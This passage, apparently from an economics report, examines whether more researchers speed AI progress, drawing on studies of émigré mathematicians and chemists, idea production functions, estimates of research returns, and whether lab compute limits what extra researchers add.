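About 1,050 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after it collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians. American universities suddenly had many more strong candidates but few new posts.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used the fact that American and Soviet mathematicians had specialised in different fields during decades of isolation. There were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. They measured how closely the earlier work of each of 29,392 American mathematicians matched Soviet specialities, then compared how output changed after 1992 for those with closer and weaker matches.

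American mathematicians whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one perfectly lost 0.13 papers a year relative to those whose mix was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or a third of the average American mathematician's output. But hardly any were that exposed. Among those who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 per cent.

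The newcomers displaced others because the number of academic jobs barely grew. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that award PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. At the 82 leading institutions it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Americans who had started publishing after 1980 were about 10 percentage points more likely to move to another institution if their own had hired an émigré. Those who moved usually went to a less productive institution, and other mathematicians stopped publishing.

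Borjas and Doran also estimated the effect on the total number of papers. Based on their careers up to 1991, American mathematicians would have been expected to publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875, and the émigrés added 371, for a total of about 9,245. By a second method, which covers the years to 2008, the total was 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the émigrés. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the United States gained 336 excellent mathematicians without a clear increase in the number of papers published.

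The number of papers may understate what mathematics gained from the émigrés, because journal space is limited. If an émigré's paper replaces a weaker one, mathematics improves but the number of papers stays the same. Citations to the combined work of Americans and émigrés rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. Displaced mathematicians who went to work on Wall Street may also have done useful work that paper counts miss.

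### German Jewish chemists and American patents

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied an earlier migration in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* and found a large increase in research. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from universities. In chemistry, 93 of the 535 academics in Germany and Austria lost their jobs, and 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States.

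Moser and colleagues compared 60 technology classes in which émigré chemists held American patents between 1920 and 1970 with 106 in which other German chemists did but émigrés did not. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose from 149 to 287 a year in the average émigré class, but only from 218 to 249 in the average comparison class. Allowing for other differences between the classes, the researchers attributed 75 extra patents per class per year to the émigrés' arrival, an increase of 31 per cent that excludes the émigrés' own patents.

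The United States might have attracted chemists whose fields were about to grow anyway. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever they later fled. With this method, the estimated increase was 71 per cent.

Most of the growth came from people who were new to these fields. Each émigré class gained 58 more new inventors a year than it otherwise would have, and about three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Some worked directly with the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

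The estimate looks too large to be the work of a few professors. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés had American patents, 157 in all, but the estimate implies about 4,500 extra patents a year (75 in each of 60 classes, counting a patent once for each class it belongs to). Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a broader movement, and they identified 34 younger chemists who also came to the United States. If so, the professors' fields partly show where a much larger group of refugees was working. The result is also less certain because many of the single-year estimates are no longer statistically significant after accounting for each class's earlier growth trend.

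### Why the two migrations had different effects

In both studies, established researchers did not benefit. American inventors who had patents before 1933 became slightly less likely to patent again if they worked in the émigrés' fields. The studies differ on whether total research grew, and the number of posts is probably the main reason.

A mathematician needed one of about 6,000 faculty posts, and that number hardly changed. A chemist could also work in industry, where companies could create a post whenever they expected an invention to cover its cost. Arnold Weissberger, a dismissed German chemist who couldn't find a university position in Britain, went to Eastman Kodak and patented inventions with an American colleague. There is also no limit on the number of patents, whereas journals have limited space.

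The studies also count different people. Borjas and Doran's totals include only mathematicians who were active before 1990, whereas newcomers to the field produced most of the increase in chemistry. But the evidence on mathematics students doesn't suggest that the totals miss a large increase. Students of the émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3 per cent of students had an émigré supervisor. Students of American supervisors in Soviet-style fields did worse than before, and Borjas and Doran estimate that the combined effect was slightly negative.

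The effect also depends on how much time research jobs have to appear. The chemistry study follows patents for 37 years after the first dismissals, and the effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. A study that stopped in 1940 would have found a much smaller effect.

### Should governments pay to train more scientists?

Romer argued that American policy had neglected the supply of scientists. The government subsidised companies that hired them, but universities had little reason to train more. Science departments marked harder than others. In the mathematics courses Romer examined, 54 per cent of students got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. About 21 per cent of white students started university intending to study natural science or engineering, but only 13 per cent of graduates took a degree in those subjects.

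Romer proposed paying universities about $1 billion a year to produce 100,000 more science and engineering graduates, or $10,000 per additional graduate. The plan also included national exams to check that standards didn't fall, and fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. Britain had shown that fast growth was possible, as the share of its 24-year-olds with a science or engineering degree rose from 2.9 per cent in 1975 to 8.5 per cent in the 1990s.

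The main objection is that graduates may go into other work. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, broadly supports training more scientists, but only if large numbers don't "leak" into jobs unrelated to innovation. How much this leakage matters depends on what the training costs. If, for illustration, only 1 in 20 of Romer's extra graduates became a researcher, the government would spend $200,000 for each researcher gained. Romer assumed that employing and equipping a researcher for one year costs the same amount, so the policy could still be worthwhile.

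A shortage of posts is a more serious problem, as Romer's own figures show. New doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in the mid-1980s to 19,000 in 1995. Universities employed 17,000 people with a recent doctorate in the early 1980s and 23,000 in 1995, but the number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500. The increase was entirely in temporary research jobs and other non-faculty positions. The people in these jobs still did research, so the extra training was not wasted, but many had no clear route to a permanent post. Romer therefore wanted the new graduates to train for work in companies.

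Evidence from Finland suggests that training more engineers can increase innovation. The country expanded its technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and people who grew up near one were more likely to become engineers. Van Reenen cites an estimate that three new technical universities raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by 20 per cent. Some of that increase may have come from the universities' own research rather than from their graduates.

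Funding also has to last long enough to employ the people it trains. Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* found that a rapid rise in the US National Institutes of Health budget, followed by a slowdown, caused serious problems in the job market for researchers. AI labs depend on investors, who can lose interest in less time than it takes a student to finish a doctorate.

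### Do frontier labs lack people or posts?

Companies do most frontier AI research and can create jobs when they expect a profit, so the field resembles chemistry in the 1930s more than mathematics in the 1990s. More qualified people could therefore, in principle, lead to more research, but the labs seem to be short of experienced researchers and to have too few jobs for newcomers.

Pay is the best evidence of a shortage of top researchers. A few well-known researchers have received offers of $100 million or more, as one would expect when demand rises and supply cannot. Much of this competition moves researchers between labs, so a lab that doubles its research staff partly by recruiting from rivals adds fewer people to the field than its own growth suggests.

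The evidence points the other way for newcomers. The labs don't appear to publish how many people apply for each research post, but MATS and doctoral programmes have many more applicants than places, and even some well-published Chinese graduates struggle to get interviews. Not all of these applicants are qualified, but employers and training programmes would not turn away so many if researchers were scarce at every level.

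Vacancies are harder to interpret. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in the year to March 2026, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. The small share of research roles could mean that the labs wanted few additional researchers, or that they recruit them through personal contacts and rarely advertise. The labs must have records of how many people applied for each post and how long it took to fill, and breaking these down by seniority would show which is true.

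If this is right, d in the formula is small for entry-level research posts. With invented values of 0.2 for d and 1 for s, 10 per cent more qualified newcomers would add less than 2 per cent to employment. The effect could be larger over a decade, as some of those newcomers become experienced enough to lead research and supervise others.

### Fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States

A country can also increase its supply of researchers by attracting them from abroad, as the United States has long done. When its universities expanded doctoral training in science and engineering between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates awarded to foreigners doubled to 9,000, while the number awarded to citizens grew only from about 8,000 to 10,000, according to Romer. Immigration makes the American supply of scientists more elastic, so less of any new research money goes to higher pay.

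That source of AI researchers has shrunk. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. But the chart behind this finding shows net flow, or arrivals minus departures, which can fall sharply even when arrivals barely change. If 1,000 people arrive and 870 leave, the net flow is 130. If 950 arrive and 924 leave the next year, it is 26, which is 80 per cent lower although arrivals have fallen by only 5 per cent. (These arrivals and departures are invented.)

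The net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The chart plots a 12-month rolling average, so these are probably people per month. On that reading, the country gained about 3,900 a year at the peak and about 310 in 2025, or nearly 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the number it had in 2025. The data exclude talent in China, so they may miss people who move between China and the United States, the two countries that produce the most notable models.

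US immigration policy has become stricter. In September 2025 the government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new petitions for the H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled workers from abroad. The fee may discourage start-ups and universities more than frontier labs, for which $100,000 is a small part of a researcher's pay. The fee can't explain most of the decline, because the net flow had peaked three years earlier.

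A fall in migration reduces American research capacity by more than it reduces the world's. Suppose a researcher would do 1 unit of research a year in India and 1.5 in the United States, because of better colleagues and more computing power. If that person stays in India, the United States loses 1.5 units, India keeps 1, and the world loses 0.5. The world loses less if an American takes the post the migrant would have filled. But if the researcher can't find a research post in India, the world may lose all 1.5 units.

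The Soviet mathematicians give a rough idea of how much moving can help. Those who went to the United States published about 1.3 papers a year between 1978 and 1991 and 1.6 a year between 1992 and 2008, an increase of about a quarter, while the output of those who stayed fell by about a quarter. Part of this difference arises because Borjas and Doran counted as émigrés only people who published abroad after 1992, which excludes anyone who emigrated and then stopped publishing. Emigration may have made these mathematicians more productive, but unlike training new ones, it did not increase the number of mathematicians in the world.

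## How much does a larger research workforce speed up AI progress?

A larger research workforce speeds up AI progress for a few years, after which progress returns to its old pace from a higher level. If research effort were permanently twice what it would otherwise have been, algorithmic efficiency would also end up about twice as high on a central estimate. Defensible assumptions give anything from 1.3 to 10 times. AI is already advancing so quickly that even doubling efficiency would bring progress forward by less than eight months.

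### The idea production function

Economists relate research effort to progress with an idea production function. The standard form comes from Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI, it is:

rate of improvement in A = c × A^φ × R^λ

Here c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster improvements come when more research happens at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of improvement. It is probably lower, because people who search at the same time often find the same thing, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did with reasoning models in January 2025. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses from this kind of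 duplication.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. Old discoveries can help, as when a better training method makes every later experiment cheaper, and this pushes φ up. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which pushes φ down. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

If φ is 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed research effort produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to achieve than the last, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. With φ at 0.5, the growth that a given effort produces falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles. If φ were above 1, growth would accelerate even if research effort stayed constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports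 that estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors put φ well below 1, and studies of software and AI also put it below 1.

The returns to research, r, combine the two exponents. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^(1 − φ). In log points, R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^(1 − φ) grows (1 − φ) times as fast as A. Therefore:

λ × growth of R = (1 − φ) × growth of A

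r = λ ÷ (1 − φ) = growth of A ÷ growth of R

The last expression lets us estimate r from the growth rates of efficiency and effort, without knowing λ or φ.

### What a single doubling of effort does

Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5 (invented values), so r is 1. Suppose also that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. Effort then suddenly doubles and keeps tripling every year from its new level.

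| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of A, compared with the old path | Level of A, compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% higher | the same |
| 1 | 20% higher | 1.38 times |
| 2 | 11% higher | 1.63 times |
| 3 | 6% higher | 1.78 times |
| 5 | 2% higher | 1.93 times |
| 10 | under 1% higher | 2.00 times |

At first the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^λ, or 1.41. But the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth advantage fades. A ends up higher by a factor of 2^r, which here is 2.

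When A triples every year, doubling A is worth about seven and a half months of growth, which is also how long effort would have taken to double. These two times match for any value of r, as long as growth is steady. A higher r makes the lasting gain larger, but it also means A was already growing faster, so the gain is worth the same amount of time.

Progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. If effort stopped growing in this example, A would still rise 2.4-fold in the first year, but by only 37 per cent in the fifth. A single large intake of new researchers therefore raises the level of AI technology without permanently changing its growth rate. A permanent increase in the growth rate requires a workforce that keeps growing faster than before, unless AI systems supply more of the effort as they improve.

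### Falling research productivity in the American economy

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). Part of the paper examines American total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of 0.27. The paper's own method gives 0.32, with 1 − φ at about 3.1 if λ is assumed to be 1. On that estimate, each time productivity doubles, a further 1 per cent gain takes 8.6 times as much research as before.

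Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed these data with a model that allows for random variation in progress. They got a similar r, about 0.25, assuming λ is above zero. However, they could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05), which would mean extra research effort adds nothing.

Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, 67 years of data give about as much information about the separate values of λ and φ as three independent observations would.

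An estimate that research has no effect on productivity probably reflects a poor measure of research effort, since hardly anybody believes the effect is zero. Bloom and colleagues divided American investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for. They were aware of the measurement problem and left out several technologies because they could not identify the relevant research. For example, the price of light fell because of work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and no statistical series covers all of that work.

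### Returns to research in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. One is Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually. Each version needs less computing power than the last to play equally well, so its record from 2013 to 2024 measures efficiency in unusual detail. They had little data for the other fields and combined it with deliberately vague prior assumptions. Except for chess, the central estimates below come from a summary in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

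| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | – |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |

All of these central estimates are well above the figure for the American economy. With an r of 0.25, 10 per cent more research effort eventually raises efficiency by 2.4 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for computer vision's r of 1.4. Software may have more room for improvement than the overall economy. But researchers in these fields also had faster computers every year, and counting only people means attributing any gains from those computers to the researchers.

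For AI as a whole, Forethought's best guess is an r between 1 and 4. It starts from the figures for computer vision and related fields, then raises them because most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, and measure how efficiently a system does an old task rather than whether it can do a new one. Forethought thinks correcting for each of these could raise r by a factor of up to about two. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they matter a great deal because doubling effort multiplies A by 2 if r is 1 and by 16 if r is 4. If computing power stopped growing, Forethought would lower its range to 0.5 to 2.

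### Why r is hard to pin down

Estimating r is difficult partly because it is unclear whose work counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess programs, it could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. A small new group usually grows faster than the larger field. If the narrow group grew by 20 log points a year and the broad one by 5 (invented rates), using the broad group would give an r four times as high for the same progress.

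Forethought's estimate for algorithms in general relies on an indirect measure of research effort. An analysis of many kinds of algorithm found that, on large problems, the median kind became 28 per cent more efficient each year. To measure effort, Forethought used the number of programming jobs in the United States, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computing degrees, which rose 20- to 25-fold. From these it estimated that effort grew by roughly 7 per cent a year, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 4. Forethought warns against relying on this figure. Most programmers never invent an algorithm, and if the number of people who do had grown by 14 per cent a year, r would be 2.

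The same substitution would give an even stranger result for AI today. SlashData's developer total grew by 14 log points a year between 2022 and 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, or grew by 110 log points, dividing that growth by the growth in developers would give an r of almost 8. A value this high is a sign that the number of programmers is the wrong measure of research input, not that programmers are extraordinarily productive AI researchers. The frontier labs' staff and computing power grew several times as fast as the number of programmers.

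Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure too, because nobody observes it directly. OpenAI's early studies, which Forethought summarises, found that the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months for image recognition but every 25 days for the video game *Dota*. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the central estimate is a halving every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold each year.

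The value of r can also change over time. The efficiency of any algorithm has a limit, and r must fall towards zero as researchers approach it. The average r over the past decade could therefore be too high for the next decade, although nobody knows how far away the limit is.

### Douglas and Verstyuk's count of computing workers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, make the strongest published case that the size of the computing workforce drives AI research. They use this formula:

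AI output = constant × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Douglas and Verstyuk calculate K, the stock of computing power in the United States, from yearly investment in computers, the falling price of computation and the rate at which old machines drop out of use. L, their measure of AI research labour, is the number of people employed in the United States as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists". With an exponent of 0.8 on L, 10 per cent more of these people would raise AI output by 7.9 per cent. They conclude that growth in labour turns almost fully into research output and that the world needs more highly skilled researchers.

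Douglas and Verstyuk based the 0.8 on the share of value created by American research and development firms that went to employees in 2017, not on data about AI. That share was about 80 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent in the whole economy. They used it because labour's exponent in a formula of this type, a Cobb–Douglas function, equals its share of income if markets are competitive. Their method sensibly avoids fitting the exponent to the trend it is meant to explain. But these firms spend most of their money on people, while frontier labs spend far more on computing power, so the same method would give a lower exponent for a frontier lab.

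To test the formula, they compared its predictions with six measures of AI output, adjusting only the constant for each.

| Measure of AI output | R² (1 is a perfect fit) | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess ratings | 0.79 | 22 |
| Index of machine-learning benchmarks | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification benchmark | 0.66 | 12 |

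The fit looks good, especially for patents and papers, but it does little to support the exponent of 0.8. Series that rise steadily over decades fit each other well even when they are barely related, as Bloom and colleagues' data showed. Computing power alone also explains the main trend. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, which is 6.9 log points a year, while computing power doubled roughly every two years, or 34.7 log points a year. With an exponent of 0.2, growth in computing power contributes 6.9 log points a year, so on these round numbers it accounts for all the growth in papers and patents and leaves none for a growing workforce to explain.

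Machine-learning benchmarks come closer to what AI researchers are trying to achieve than a count of papers does, but the formula does worse on them. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, which rises when somebody beats a record or introduces a new test. The index grew by 23 to 28 log points a year, doubling every two and a half to three years. That is about three to four times as fast as papers and patents grew over the long run.

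They suspect that AI's share of all computing power has risen, whereas the formula assumes that it is constant. As evidence, they cite Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computers in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. That is a rise of 15 log points a year, but with an exponent of 0.2 it adds only 3 log points a year to predicted output, far too little to close the gap. The computing power used to train leading models grew much faster, doubling every six months, and using that rate would close the gap.

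A rising AI share of the workforce could explain the gap equally well. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the occupation they count is broader than AI. They argue that this does no harm as long as AI researchers are a constant fraction of it, because the constant in the formula then absorbs the difference. But that fraction has changed. AI development makes up a larger share of American job postings than it used to, and the frontier labs' staff has grown far faster than the number of developers. If the true number of AI researchers had been growing by 20 to 26 log points a year, the formula would match the benchmarks with no change to computing power, but the data cannot show which explanation is right.

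The formula also treats different kinds of output alike. Papers and patents are counted per year, while a benchmark score measures the level AI has reached. If the workforce and its computers stopped growing, the formula would predict that scores stop rising, whereas in Jones's model researchers would keep making discoveries, but more slowly. The inputs cover only the United States, while the papers and patents come from all over the world, so growth in Chinese research raises output without being counted in L.

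Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI researchers are a constant share of computing workers. Under this assumption, the number of AI researchers grows by the same percentage as the number of computing workers, so pass-through is 1 by construction. Their results are therefore not evidence that pass-through is actually 1.

### An estimate from AI research teams

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used data from AI research itself to estimate the contributions of people and computing power. They compared 136 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they measured how much it improved on the baseline results in other papers of the time, how much computing power its training took and how strong its authors were. To measure author strength, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's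 citations and its journal's standing from its authors' records.

One per cent more of this "human capital" was associated with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress, and one per cent more computing power with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress. Human capital therefore accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined effect, less than the 80 per cent found by Douglas and Verstyuk. The two effects sum to between 0.42 and 0.47, which is a rough estimate of λ. A team that doubled both inputs would progress 34 to 39 per cent faster.

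However, a team can raise its human capital without adding people, by replacing an average author with an outstanding one. Human capital also has no natural unit, so there is no way to say how many extra people would raise it by 1 per cent. Because the comparison is between teams, it misses duplication that arises when a whole field expands and many teams pursue the same idea, so λ for the field could be lower. Part of the measured effect of computing power comes from training a larger model, which improves the score even if the team has no new ideas.

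### Weighting each input by its share of spending

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a single headcount. They treat research effort as a combination of researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and the computing power that runs AI systems for research (K, which in Douglas and Verstyuk's formula means all computing power). Each input's growth counts in proportion to its share of research spending:

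growth of R = share of L × growth of L + share of E × growth of E + share of K × growth of K

Suppose a lab has two inputs and spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on experimental compute. If it spends well, the last dollar adds as much research effort in either use, because otherwise the lab would move money from one to the other. Increasing both inputs by 1 per cent costs $1 million and raises research effort by 1 per cent. Researchers account for $0.4 million of that cost, so increasing their number alone by 1 per cent raises effort by 0.4 per cent. The elasticity of research effort to the number of researchers therefore equals their share of spending.

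Suppose, using invented figures, that the shares of the three inputs are 40 per cent for researchers, 50 per cent for experimental compute and 10 per cent for AI systems' computing power. In one year, researchers double, experimental compute triples and AI systems' computing power grows tenfold. Research effort then grows by 0.4 × 69 + 0.5 × 110 + 0.1 × 230, or about 106 log points, which is nearly a tripling. The doubling of researchers contributes only about a quarter of those log points.

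This measure is clearly better than counting programmers, because software developers affect it only if somebody employs them as researchers. It assumes that labs spend efficiently. If they don't, the shares reflect what labs believe each input is worth. Frontier labs also publish too little to calculate the shares. In principle, one could instead subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. If a budget tripled while average input prices fell by a fifth, effort would be 3.75 times as large. But computing gets cheaper while salaries rise, and no existing price index combines the two for AI research.

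Cunningham and colleagues settle for a rough calculation. Staff at frontier labs and the world's AI computing capacity have each grown about threefold a year, so research effort must have grown at about the same rate, whatever the shares of staff and computing in it. They put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year too, which makes r equal to 1.

However, estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The threefold figure is for pretraining alone. Estimates that include later stages are 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) and 10-fold (Ho, 2026). Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put progress in pretraining at only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. The training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Lab staff may also have grown more slowly than threefold. If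 so, and if researchers account for most of the spending, research effort also grew more slowly than threefold.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles every year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The table's figure for small models is a poor guide to frontier labs, and its 10-fold estimate is more than twice as high as any other. An r between about 0.8 and 2 seems most reasonable. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but effort has not grown steadily in recent months. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has jumped and efficiency has not yet caught up, dividing efficiency growth by effort growth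 will give too low an r for a few years.

The time that extra researchers save is less uncertain than r. Suppose researchers make up 40 per cent of research spending (an invented share), and their number becomes and stays 10 per cent higher than it would have been. Research effort would rise by 3.9 per cent. If effort is tripling every year, it would have grown that much in 13 days anyway, so AI progress would eventually run about 13 days ahead of its old path, whatever r is. If effort were growing by only 10 per cent a year, the same extra researchers would put progress nearly five months ahead.

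## Does a shortage of computing power limit what extra researchers add?

Yes, because researchers need computers to test their ideas, but how much it limits them depends on how many researchers a lab adds. If it adds 10 per cent, the gain depends mainly on the share of its research budget spent on people, which is probably well under half. If it adds ten times as many, the gain also depends on whether researchers can work with fewer or smaller experiments, and published estimates of how well they can do this contradict each other.

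Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will work. A researcher who thinks a different mix of data would improve a language model has to train one model on the usual mix and another on the new one, then compare them. Small models take less computing power to train, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the researcher repeats the test at several sizes. Each run occupies chips for hours or weeks. If all the lab's chips are busy, a colleague with an equally good idea has to wait to test it.

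### How researchers and compute combine

Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here a is the weight on experimental compute, between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0, the inputs are strict complements, so more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Douglas and Verstyuk used. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can largely make up for missing compute.

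Suppose that E and L both start at 1 and have equal weights, and that a lab then hires ten times as many researchers without buying any chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort becomes:

R = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10)^(−1) = 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8

The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed.

| σ | 10% more researchers | Twice as many | Ten times as many | A hundred times as many |
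|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.050 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

If σ is 0.5, hiring more people can never more than double the lab's effort, but if σ is 1 or higher, hiring can increase it without limit.

For a 10 per cent increase, though, σ makes almost no difference unless it is very close to zero. Even at 0.1, effort would rise by 3.8 per cent. Growth in the number of programmers is likely to change the number of researchers by modest percentages, so the weights matter more than σ. Ten per cent more researchers would add only about 2 per cent to effort if compute had a weight of 80 per cent instead of 50. σ becomes decisive when research labour grows several-fold, as it could if AI agents did the work.

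A lab that expands both its research staff and its compute tenfold gets ten times the research effort at any value of σ. Compute therefore limits what extra researchers add only when it grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

### What labs buy when computing gets cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 firm-years, a firm-year being one company in one year. (The periods they list for each lab add up to only 25.)

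They could not observe how much research each mix of people and chips would have produced, so they used prices. A lab that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries. How much more depends on σ:

ln(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(salary ÷ price of compute)

Suppose salaries stay the same and the price of computing halves. If σ is 0.5, a lab uses 1.4 times as much computing per researcher, and its computing bill per researcher falls. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much and the bill doesn't change. If σ is 2.58, it uses six times as much and the bill triples. A lab that spends a larger share of its budget on computing when the price falls is treating computing and researchers as substitutes.

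Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook and the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using. They took pay figures from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records.

The estimate of σ was 2.58 in the raw-compute model, which measures compute by the number of calculations. Computing had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs had bought much more of it per employee.

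Their frontier-experiments model measures compute by the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models:

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a lab can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. In this model, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing power are strict complements.

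The two models disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose the price of computing halves and the largest training run becomes four times as big. A test at one hundredth of that size then needs four times as many calculations at half the price, so it costs twice as much. When labs' spending on computing per researcher rose, they were buying more calculations as these got cheaper according to one model, but paying higher prices for experiments they could not do without according to the other.

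The estimates are also less precise than they look. With standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data, the 95 per cent range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the raw-compute model and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier-experiments model. At 0.7, the top of the second range, ten times the researchers would raise effort 2.4-fold, whereas extra researchers would add nothing if researchers and compute were strict complements.

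| Version of the analysis | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the variations as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the frontier-experiments model but not for the raw-compute model. There, changing how they calculated compute prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, and the result for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The evidence that people can replace chips is therefore more fragile than it appears from the headline number.

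The last row addresses a different concern. If researchers become more productive, a lab may both pay them more and give them more chips, which would look like substitution in the data even if there were none. Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages near each lab to isolate changes in pay unrelated to AI research, and the results were almost the same.

### How much compute goes to research?

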